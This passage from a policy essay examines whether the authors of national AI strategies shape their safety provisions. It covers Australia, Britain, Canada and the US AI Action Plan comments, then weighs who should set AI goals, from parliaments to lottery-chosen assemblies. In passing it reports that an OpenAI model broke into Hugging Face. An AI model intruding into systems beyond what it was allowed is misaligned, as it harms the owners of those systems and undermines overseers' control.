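|---|---|---|
| Growth-minded governments | 40 strategies, 8 with a binding duty | 10 strategies, 2 with a binding duty |
| Cautious governments | 10 strategies, 7 with a binding duty | 40 strategies, 28 with a binding duty |
| All governments | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The bottom row is misleading on its own because it doesn't account for what each government wanted before it chose an author. Without that information, authors from industry appear to halve the chance of a binding duty.

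The British case looks a lot like the top left cell. In his terms of reference, Peter Kyle asked an investor for growth and didn't mention safety. In Canada, the industry department set the themes before it appointed the task force. Critics of the Trump administration describe the same thing in the United States. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, told Tech Policy Press that the administration had brought technology companies "right into the heart of the White House" from its first day. If she is right, industry later succeeded with the administration's AI plan partly because technology companies already had access to the White House.

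Authors can still influence a strategy's safety provisions, because a government's preferences are often vague and an author can make them specific. But a simple comparison of strategies by author will exaggerate this influence.

### Comparisons that hold something constant

Comparisons within one country remove some of these differences. Labor governed Australia from the first guardrails proposal to the promise of frontier duties. Ed Husic, the first minister in charge of the policy, proposed the guardrails and was still the minister when the government paused them. His successor, Tim Ayres, published a plan without them and was still the minister when the government promised new duties eleven months later. Each minister oversaw both a strict phase and a lax one, so the change of minister can't explain most of the changes in policy.

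Public input doesn't explain the change in policy well either. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined the government's 2023 consultation on responsible AI and found little sign that officials responded to the submissions. The consultation drew 510 submissions, and of those published, individuals wrote 36 percent and companies 24 percent. Husic's guardrails followed that consultation. According to Andrews, the government later cited feedback on the guardrails as one reason for the plan that replaced them. Both policies followed consultations, so ministers could point to public feedback for either.

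Matt Clifford took commissions from two successive British governments. He worked on safety for the first and growth for the second, as each had asked, so in Britain too the client seems to have mattered more than the author.

Canada's task force comes closest to a controlled comparison, because four people answered the same three questions on safety for the same minister in the same month. Three asked for binding rules and the fourth, who came from an AI company, did not, as one would expect if people's backgrounds shape their advice. But the government left out the firmest of those requests, so the members' backgrounds seem to have affected what they recommended more than what ministers adopted. With only four people, though, a different choice of members could have reversed the result.

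### Other things that move a score

Timing could explain much of what the table shows. South Korea's Assembly passed its law on 26 December 2024, less than a month before Donald Trump returned to office. South Korea is the only one of the six countries with a general AI law that binds developers, and the only one that had finished legislating by then. Within weeks, Australia had paused its guardrails and Canada's bill had died, though the Canadian bill died because Trudeau resigned, not because of Washington. Andrews also describes a wider retreat, including a European proposal to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Almost anyone writing a strategy in 2025 would probably have made it light on regulation.

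Scandals push the other way, toward stricter rules, and they do so faster. Within three months of the news of OpenAI's breach, Australia's government promised to place duties on developers. The same party, prime minister and responsible minister had earlier decided against a general AI law. Scandals don't always have this effect, since British ministers still refused a frontier AI law after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

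Elections can stop a policy without anyone deciding against it. In Australia, the guardrails stalled as an election approached, and in South Korea, the first bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Anyone who attributes a weak provision to its author first has to rule out election timing as the cause.

### What studies of many strategies find

Researchers have compared the texts of far more strategies, but for other purposes. They mostly record what a strategy contains and don't record who wrote the first draft.

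Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, closely read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and grouped their arguments by theme. All four governments made similar arguments that AI is inevitable, that their country needs it to compete, and that the future is uncertain enough to require leadership, but they hoped to build very different societies with it.

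Their documents came from different kinds of author, including a French expert group, China's State Council and a White House summit on AI for industry. The shared story is modest evidence against the idea that each kind of author frames AI in its own way. But the two researchers were studying rhetoric and deliberately paid less attention to funding and regulation, and governments that tell the same story can still regulate differently.

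In *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime read 31 strategies and identified 13 jobs that governments gave themselves, such as regulation, research and support for companies. They then used topic modelling, in which software finds words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each document deals with each group of words. Both methods pointed to three roles for the state, which they called development, control and promotion.

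Every strategy discussed state development of AI, control of AI and promotion of private companies, but in different proportions. Post-Soviet and East Asian governments wrote most about development, EU members about control, and the United States, Britain and Ireland about promotion. This grouping suggests that a country's political tradition and neighbours have a considerable influence on its strategy. It doesn't rule out that who writes the strategy also has an effect, because neighbouring governments may hire similar advisers.

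For each item, Faveri and Bhasin gave each of the 74 strategies a 1 if it contained the item and a 0 if it didn't, and kept the passage that justified the decision. Nearly all the strategies mention ethical use, so practically every kind of author must have included it. An effect of origin would be easier to find in the focus on laws and regulation, which appears in fewer than 30 strategies. But a 1 can mean either a vague intention to review the law or a duty backed by fines, so the coding can't place a country on the strength scale.

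Counting words has a similar weakness. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of strategies in the Gulf, combines close reading with a standard measure of how distinctive a word is:

weight of a word = how often it appears in a document × (number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain it)

With six strategies, the second part of the formula is 6 for a word found in only one of them and 1 for a word found in all six. If all six mention "safety", the word gets the smallest multiplier, even if one government plans to fine developers and the other five plan to do nothing. The method is good at finding unusual topics, but it doesn't measure the strength of a safety provision, which depends on who must do what and what happens if they refuse.

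### What insiders say about industry influence

Interviews can reveal meetings and motives that never appear in published texts. Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They granted interviewees anonymity and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees were in the United States. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

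Most interviewees didn't think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried that its influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies want regulation to keep rivals out. One former congressional staffer thought that big companies might ask for rules that match what they already do, so that competitors bear the cost of catching up. OpenAI supported compulsory parental controls in Europe after introducing its own, which fits that description.

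The most quoted figure from this research is the 15 interviews in which people named agenda-setting as an important channel. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewer showed people a table of possible channels on a screen before asking which mattered most. They could add others, but seeing a list tends to shape the answer. The interviews also took place a year before Trump's second term, so they can't show how his administration works with the companies.

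Industry's greater knowledge is one reason to expect it to have influence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for that advantage in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. After adjusting for comment length, they found that universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many.

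Companies don't seem to overwhelm officials with evidence in public comments, perhaps because they can also lobby, testify and talk to the press. Tran and colleagues left out more than 10,000 very short comments, mostly from individuals, so their results describe organised commenters better than the public. A citation count also doesn't show whether an official found a comment persuasive. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of 854 federal rules, in which agencies did not change the binding text in response to about two-thirds of the comments they cited.

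### The 10,068 comments on the US AI Action Plan

The United States has the best public record for tracing requests into a national AI strategy. The White House accepted comments on its AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025, published 10,068 of them in April and released the plan on 23 July, so anyone can compare the comments with the plan.

Trump's executive order of January 2025 had committed the government to the main objective, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", before anyone commented. Commenters could still influence how the government pursued it.

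For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka sorted all the comments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a trial, that model and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of commenter but only 85 percent on the commenter's outlook. The researchers discarded 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", a very mixed group that includes private individuals, trade associations and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

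Carvão and colleagues found that industry generally wanted light regulation and American leadership, while civil society groups cared more about trust and accountability. Few companies other than Anthropic made safety their main theme. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing if models proved to pose critical national security risks. The researchers finished in June, a month before the plan came out, so they couldn't check whose requests had succeeded.

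Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan made that comparison for the IAPP, using the 755 comments that came from organisations.

| Subject | What commenters wanted | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | A very common request | Included |
| Data centres and energy | A common request for more of both | Included, with larger cuts to environmental rules than commenters had suggested |
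| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority |
| Copyright | A worry for many organisations and nearly all individuals | Nothing |
| A federal privacy law | A frequent request | Nothing |
| Guardrails on high-risk uses | A frequent request | No guardrails |

The last row is the most relevant to safety. Some organisations that shared the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation still saw a need for guardrails, so the administration wasn't simply doing what every company asked when it left them out. Its own outlook explains the omission at least as well as company requests do. The "woke AI" row supports the same explanation, because there the White House went well beyond what commenters had asked for.

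*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, focuses on comments from seven AI companies and finds closer matches with the plan. Meta had asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, and the plan directed officials to explore one. OpenAI had asked for data centres to be exempt from some environmental reviews, and the plan proposed such exemptions. Matches this specific are better evidence of influence than a shared wish for growth, because a company and the plan's writers are unlikely to think of the same obscure permit independently.

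Dinesh goes too far in treating the matches as proof of influence. He cites agencies' legal duty to consider the comments they receive, but that duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule, and the plan was only advisory. He also credits Meta with the section on open models, which anyone can download, because no other leading AI company in his sample had raised the subject. But Carvão and colleagues found that IBM had also argued for open models and the US Chamber of Commerce had asked for investment to support them.

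Companies' influence also had limits. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls in some form, but the administration chose stricter enforcement. And companies didn't always push for weaker safety provisions. Amazon and Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks, and the plan promised more work on testing, a step 3 provision that industry may have strengthened.

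The two comparisons differ on the origin of one important item. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, to discourage strict ones. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan list this among the administration's own ideas, while Dinesh connects it to requests from Amazon, Google and OpenAI for federal rules to override state laws. Both can be right, because a request may be unusual among 755 organisations and still be common among the largest companies. If officials gave those companies more weight, a count of comments would not show it.

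The day before the plan's release, 95 groups called for a "People's AI Action Plan" instead, according to Fortune (2025), and one organiser expected the official version to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The comparisons support only part of that forecast. Nobody seems to have traced every provision back through all 10,068 comments, but much of the groundwork exists. The think tank Institute for Progress built a public tool for analysing the recommendations, described in its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

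### Evidence that would settle the question

If a government replaced an author for an unrelated reason, such as illness, kept the same brief, and ended up with a different safety provision, that would be convincing evidence that a strategy's origin affects its safety provisions. Drafts and submissions would also help trace a provision to its source. An outsider probably supplied a provision if it first appeared in their draft, with unusual details that no earlier government draft or rival submission contained.

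A safety provision that survives a change of author would be evidence against the origin of a strategy affecting its safety provisions. So would a provision that changes under the same author, as happened in Australia in November 2026. It would also be evidence against an effect if the date, the governing party and recent incidents predicted safety provisions, and knowing the author didn't improve the prediction.

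Researchers would need the brief for each strategy, the names of the people considered to write it, each dated draft, and the options removed along the way. Governments rarely publish these together. Researchers would also need a record of what ministers had said about AI regulation before they appointed anyone. Two people should then score each strategy's safety provisions without knowing who wrote it, because someone who expects an industry author to be lax will tend to score the provisions as lax.

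Suppose the true gap is as large as the one in the invented example, with binding duties in 30 percent of strategies by industry authors and 60 percent of the rest. A researcher would need about 42 strategies of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The 95 countries with a published strategy might just be enough, but they would be far too few once the researcher compared only governments with similar preferences, in similar years, under similar pressure from Washington.

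American states may make a better comparison because they share a federal government and a legal tradition, and many have set up committees to advise on AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines these committees' reports and finds that industry appears to have played the most central role in most of them, followed by government and academics. Many of the recommendations were vague, such as Alaska's to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". A researcher could record each committee's membership, score its recommendations, and see which ones the legislature passed. Legislators choose committee members too, so the selection problem would remain, but there would be more cases and fewer differences between them.

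A government could also run its own small test by giving the same brief to two drafters with different backgrounds, such as a developer's policy team and a consumer group, and publishing both drafts before ministers choose. The differences between the drafts would show how much the advice depends on who writes it, and the final strategy would show how much of that difference ministers kept.

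## Who has the best claim to set the goals

A national AI strategy commits public money, and sometimes legal force, to goals that many residents would not have chosen. Anyone who claims the right to set the goals should be able to give those residents a reason to accept them. Each of the five arguments below combines a premise about what goal-setting requires with a premise about who can provide it.

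| Claimant | What goal-setting requires | Why this group qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Permission from the public, who must be able to withdraw it | Voters chose the ministers, directly or through parliament, and can remove them |
| Parliament | Public reasons, tested by people who want to find fault with them | Members debate in public, and the opposition gains by exposing mistakes |
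| Experts | Good judgement of what AI can do and what could go wrong | They study these questions full time |
| AI developers | Knowledge of the newest systems, and the ability to act on the goals | They build the systems and would have to carry out many of the safety measures |
| Citizens chosen by lottery | Judgement that reflects the whole population and nobody's career | They are a rough cross-section of residents and never face re-election |

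Voters give ministers permission only in a loose sense, because they choose a whole programme at once. Their power to remove ministers matters more, because they can use it in response to something nobody mentioned at the last election, such as an AI disaster.

Parliaments also have an opposition that wants to win elections. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, draws on John Stuart Mill's view that a deliberating body drifts towards "collective mediocrity" unless some members have a reason to push back. Mill accepted that some of the resulting disagreement would be useless. Party discipline can also suppress useful disagreement.

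Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but their estimates don't determine how much growth a country should give up to avoid it. They may also be less independent than they seem. Aaronson and Moreno point out that AI experts often work for the main suppliers of AI or have ties to them.

Developers' knowledge is a good reason to question them closely, and their role in carrying out the goals is a reason to ask them what is feasible. But having to act on the goals does not entitle developers to set them, just as a factory owner who has to install filters is not entitled to set the pollution limit.

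AI companies already make some choices of this kind on their own. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes what its Claude models should value and how they should act. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, treats it as serious work but argues that being open about a decision doesn't give a company democratic authority to make it. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, similarly think companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

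The public may not agree. Aaronson and Moreno cite polling in which people preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves. If a country wants this, its parliament can delegate the job to companies by law and take it back later. If a company starts setting the rules without that delegation, there is no such way to take the job back.

### Participation and results

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two reasons for people to obey a policy they dislike. "Input legitimacy" comes from a process that responds to what the governed want, and "output legitimacy" comes from policies that solve problems they share. Ministers, parliaments and citizens' assemblies rely mainly on input legitimacy, while experts and developers rely on output legitimacy.

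Scharpf thinks that neither public input nor good results can fully make up for a lack of the other. A popular strategy that left hospitals open to AI-assisted attacks would fail on results. A strategy that a laboratory wrote in private could work well and still leave people with no say over its goals.

Results are a poor basis for choosing goals, because nobody can judge whether a strategy worked without knowing what it was meant to achieve. If AI adoption triples and wages stagnate, the strategy has succeeded by one objective and failed by another. Output legitimacy, which rests on results, is more useful where almost everyone already shares the goal, such as keeping intruders out of medical records.

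Expert independence can be combined with democratic control, as it is in central banks. They set interest rates without asking voters, but Scharpf notes that independent agencies like these generally rest on legislation that specifies their purposes and means, and that an ordinary law could revoke their independence. An AI safety institute could be similarly free to fail a model in testing once parliament had specified which harms the institute should prevent.

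Scharpf also argues that policies need more justification the more they interfere with people's lives, liberty or property. By that standard, a minister could reasonably launch a training course for small firms with little formal process, but letting AI companies copy protected work or deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept requires a stronger mandate.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput", the quality of what happens between the public's input and the final policy, including accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. Canada was fairly transparent in publishing its raw consultation answers, although its officials controlled the questions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) warns that people who judge AI governance only by its effects can overlook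 procedure altogether.

### People abroad and people not yet born

All of these arguments leave open who "the public" is. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and credit the political scientist Robert Dahl with its modern use. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately listed its awkward consequences. For example, a friend in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

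AI makes the suggestion a little less absurd. American restrictions cut Australians off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and no Australian had a vote on them. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) reason that because AI affects everyone, its development and use should arguably be under democratic control.

A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a law binds. It fits national elections better but would exclude the Australians, whom the American restrictions affected but did not bind. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties with even the best version of this principle and suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

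The all-affected principle could also give companies too much influence. Many people think that those a decision affects more should have more influence over it. On that view, an AI developer facing a costly licence could claim a far larger say than an ordinary resident. One way to avoid this is to count only fundamental interests, such as safety and freedom from domination, a reading of the principle that Fung and Gray list among several. This would exclude a company's profit margin but probably include a worker's livelihood.

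Outsiders can also have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak in a public forum and a duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect outsiders. Governments already accept such a duty for pollution. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously harm a neighbour's environment must notify and consult that neighbour. A government could do the same before adopting an AI strategy that would affect other countries' access to models or chips.

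Future people can't speak in any forum. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that the all-affected principle doesn't require including people who will live several generations from now, because present decisions can't affect them. A well-known philosophical argument supports this claim, though it sounds plainly false. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born, and none of them is worse off because of the policy, since they wouldn't otherwise have existed.

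The argument does little to excuse a reckless AI strategy. Many of the people who would suffer from an accident in 2050 are already alive. Leaving a ruined world may also be wrong even if nobody is worse off as a result. Under a 2015 law, Wales has appointed a commissioner to advocate for future generations, who cannot veto decisions. Public bodies there must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to.

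### Should citizens chosen by lottery decide?

Hélène Landemore, who wants a global assembly on frontier AI, thinks lawmakers should be chosen by lottery instead of elected. She told Chwalisz, in *Politics Without Politicians*, that elections concentrate power among people who are wealthy, educated, well connected and keen to rule. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of power. She also expects a more varied group to draw on more information and reach decisions closer to what the wider public wants.

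In Landemore's *What if Representative Democracy Isn't the Only Way?*, hundreds of people would meet for months. They would be paid and get help from experts and civil servants. Their proposals would enter the legislative process, go to a referendum, or become law directly. Replying to critics in a symposium introduced by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, Landemore accepts an elected executive as long as it answers to the citizens' legislature, and says that the system needs referendums to be legitimate.

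Landemore doesn't think adding advisory assemblies to existing parliaments is enough. She considers such assemblies too weak and thinks politicians can use them to give an illusion of public control. She also warns that giving an assembly real power without reducing parliament's could set the two against each other and paralyse both.

Her most direct example of binding power is Michigan, where 13 ordinary voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) drew the state's electoral maps in 2021. They had a good claim to do this, because politicians who draw maps choose their own voters. A federal court later struck down 13 districts in the Detroit area because the commission had relied too heavily on race. So courts can check a citizens' body, but ordinary people with final authority can make serious legal mistakes.

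The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that letting a lottery-chosen body make binding decisions requires "blind deference" from everyone outside it. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines deference as blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. Someone who votes for a party because it shares her values has such a reason, even if she knows nothing about AI. Lafont argues that someone who must obey a lottery-chosen body has no such reason, because she can't tell whether its majority or its minority thinks as she does.

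Lafont accepts delegation and expertise, but she argues that because laws coerce people, those who make them owe everyone else a justification that takes their views seriously, even when those views are mistaken. They owe this justification even if their decision is correct. In *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, Lafont and Urbinati add that elected politicians risk losing office if they ignore voters, while assembly members return to private life whatever they decide.

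One reply builds on Lafont's concession to the philosopher Robert Goodin that deferring to a majority is not blind if a person does it because majority rule gives her the best chance of getting her way. If 65 percent of a perfectly representative assembly supports a rule after hearing the evidence, a resident picked at random would have had about a 65 percent chance of supporting it too, had she heard the same evidence. That gives her some reason to expect that she would agree with the assembly, so "blind" is too strong a word for the average resident's deference.

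An assembly chosen by lottery may show what most people would have thought, but that is little comfort to someone who knows she isn't average, such as a songwriter considering its proposal on copyright. She may want a representative she can lobby and then vote against, which a lottery doesn't give her.

Landemore's supporters can answer that accountability also means explaining oneself. Officials chosen by lot in ancient Athens had to account for their conduct at the end of their term. An assembly could likewise publish its reasons for outsiders to judge, but outsiders still couldn't replace the members or reverse the decision.

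Landemore also points out that elected chambers are much less representative than assemblies, with too many wealthy, educated men. That is true, but it doesn't show that elections should be abolished. Before abolishing them, Porter, in *Policy by the People*, would like to see an assembly use final authority successfully on a pressing national issue. He also doubts that a lottery can abolish political leadership. In the French climate convention that Landemore observed, a forceful surgeon won great respect from the other members despite his outbursts. Tired or shy participants might happily let someone like him lead.

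Lafont and Urbinati would let civil society groups start the process. A group that collected enough signatures for a proposal could send it to a citizens' assembly, which would examine and improve it. Parliament would then have to debate and decide on it, or voters would decide in a referendum. Under this system, the Canadian groups that wanted to ask whether the country should adopt AI at all could have put that question to an assembly themselves. Politicians may resist, however, as the Flemish parliament did when it voted down a bill for citizen-initiated assemblies.

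An elected parliament has the best claim to make the final decision on objectives, because voters can remove its members and its opposition has a reason to speak for those who lose out. A citizens' assembly has a better claim than a single adviser to propose objectives, since it is more representative and its members have less to gain. Ministers should choose how to pursue the objectives, with experts and developers advising them on the facts.

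### How values get into the facts

This division assumes that advisers can supply facts without choosing goals, which is only partly true. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be.

A safety test shows the problem. Suppose that the probability that a new model is dangerous is *p*, releasing a dangerous model would cost *L*, and delaying a safe one would cost *C*. Delay is the better choice when:

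*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, delay is justified when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, but if it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Two testers who both put the chance at 5 percent could therefore give opposite advice. A tester who tells a minister only that a model is "safe enough" has already judged how much worse a disaster would be than a needless delay, perhaps without noticing.

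Economists make similar choices when they discount future losses. A$100 billion of damage in 50 years counts as about A$37 billion today at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, but only A$3.4 billion at 7 percent, the central rate Australian officials have long used. The choice between these rates depends partly on how much people in 2076 should count, not only on facts about AI.

Companies can influence goals in the same way by choosing which facts to collect, even if those facts are accurate. For example, the Australian report that OpenAI paid for covered only paths to AI growth.

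The distinction between ends and facts is still useful. A tester can publish the 5 percent estimate and let elected politicians choose the threshold. An economist can show the result at several discount rates, and parliament can choose a rate before it sees which policy comes out ahead. Advisers will still make some judgements, such as which dangers to test for, so it helps to have more than one adviser and to know who pays them.

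### Rules for dividing the work

Governments have already tried most of the rules that would limit advisers to advising, usually in fields other than AI. Since 2015, Irish law has required lobbyists to report whom they contacted, what they discussed and what result they wanted. They file every four months, so a contact can take nearly five months to appear on the public register. That is too slow for a strategy written in a single autumn, but faster and more reliable than a freedom of information request, which is how OpenAI's correspondence with the Australian government became public.

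The Irish register doesn't show whether a lobbyist's wording reached the final text. Governments need to publish drafts to show that. A US executive order of 1993 requires agencies to identify the changes made to major regulations during White House review and specify which ones the reviewers suggested. Congress's auditors have repeatedly found gaps in those records. Following the rule takes little extra time because the drafts already exist, though officials may make sensitive arguments by phone instead.

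Conflict-of-interest rules can change a decision. In 2005 an American drug advisory panel voted narrowly to let the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra be sold. The New York Times found that ten of its 32 members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers, and that without them both votes would have gone the other way. Congress capped the number of exemptions for such advisers in 2007, then removed the cap in 2012 after the drug regulator complained that it couldn't fill its panels. Because the pool of AI experts is also small, a government could let those with financial ties give evidence but not vote or draft the strategy. That arrangement would also have suited Matt Clifford, whose investments the British government published only after his review had ended.

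Public money can pay for analysis that is independent of companies with a stake in the result. Since 1986, the CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecaster, has estimated how parties' election programmes would affect the budget, jobs and incomes. Voters can compare the parties on the same assumptions, but the work can take months, and parties have learned to write promises that do well in the CPB's model. A version for AI policy should include expected losses from accidents as well as growth.

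Groups that can't afford economists or lawyers may need funding as well. When Canada held an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley in the 1970s, the judge leading it, Thomas Berger, arranged public funding for Indigenous and environmental groups so that they could bring their own evidence and question the companies' experts. He recommended a ten-year delay, and the pipeline did not go ahead. The inquiry took about three years, which is far too long for an AI strategy, but funding a few expert submissions would take much less time.

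A duty to answer an assembly makes it harder to ignore. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had such a duty since 2019 and must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation. In the symposium with Mansbridge, Landemore says that the council chosen by lottery there shaped the parliament's agenda and debates for more than a year.

France's climate convention shows the limits of a looser promise. President Emmanuel Macron told the convention that he would send its proposals to regulators, a referendum or parliament. The 150 members met for seven weekends over nine months and approved 149 proposals. Porter writes that almost all of them became law, while Landemore puts the share at 25 percent or more. They may disagree about whether a weakened proposal counts, and a duty to answer each proposal in writing would have settled much of that disagreement. Members also chose not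 to ask for a referendum because they feared losing it, although Landemore says polls found majority support for 13 of their 14 main proposals.

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is a useful model for a parliamentary vote on objectives. An independent committee advises on a five-year limit on emissions, ministers propose a limit and explain any departure from the advice, and both houses of parliament must approve it. The committee gave its advice on the sixth limit in December 2020, and the limit became law in June 2021. Britain met the first three limits, partly because of a recession and the decline of coal. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that ministers' plans for meeting later limits fell short of the Act's requirements.

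Emissions are easier to measure than the benefits or dangers of AI, so a vote on AI objectives would leave courts with less to enforce. The vote would still force ministers to say in public whether safety was a limit or something they could trade for investment.

An assembly as long as the French one, followed by a vote on the British timetable, would take about 15 months. Neither of Australia's first two positions on AI rules lasted that long. A government should therefore reserve this slow procedure for objectives and limits, and let ministers change particular duties more quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers could impose urgent rules at once, but the rules lapsed unless parliament approved them within 28 days. Members sometimes voted on rules that ministers had already replaced, so a similar procedure for AI would need a shorter deadline.
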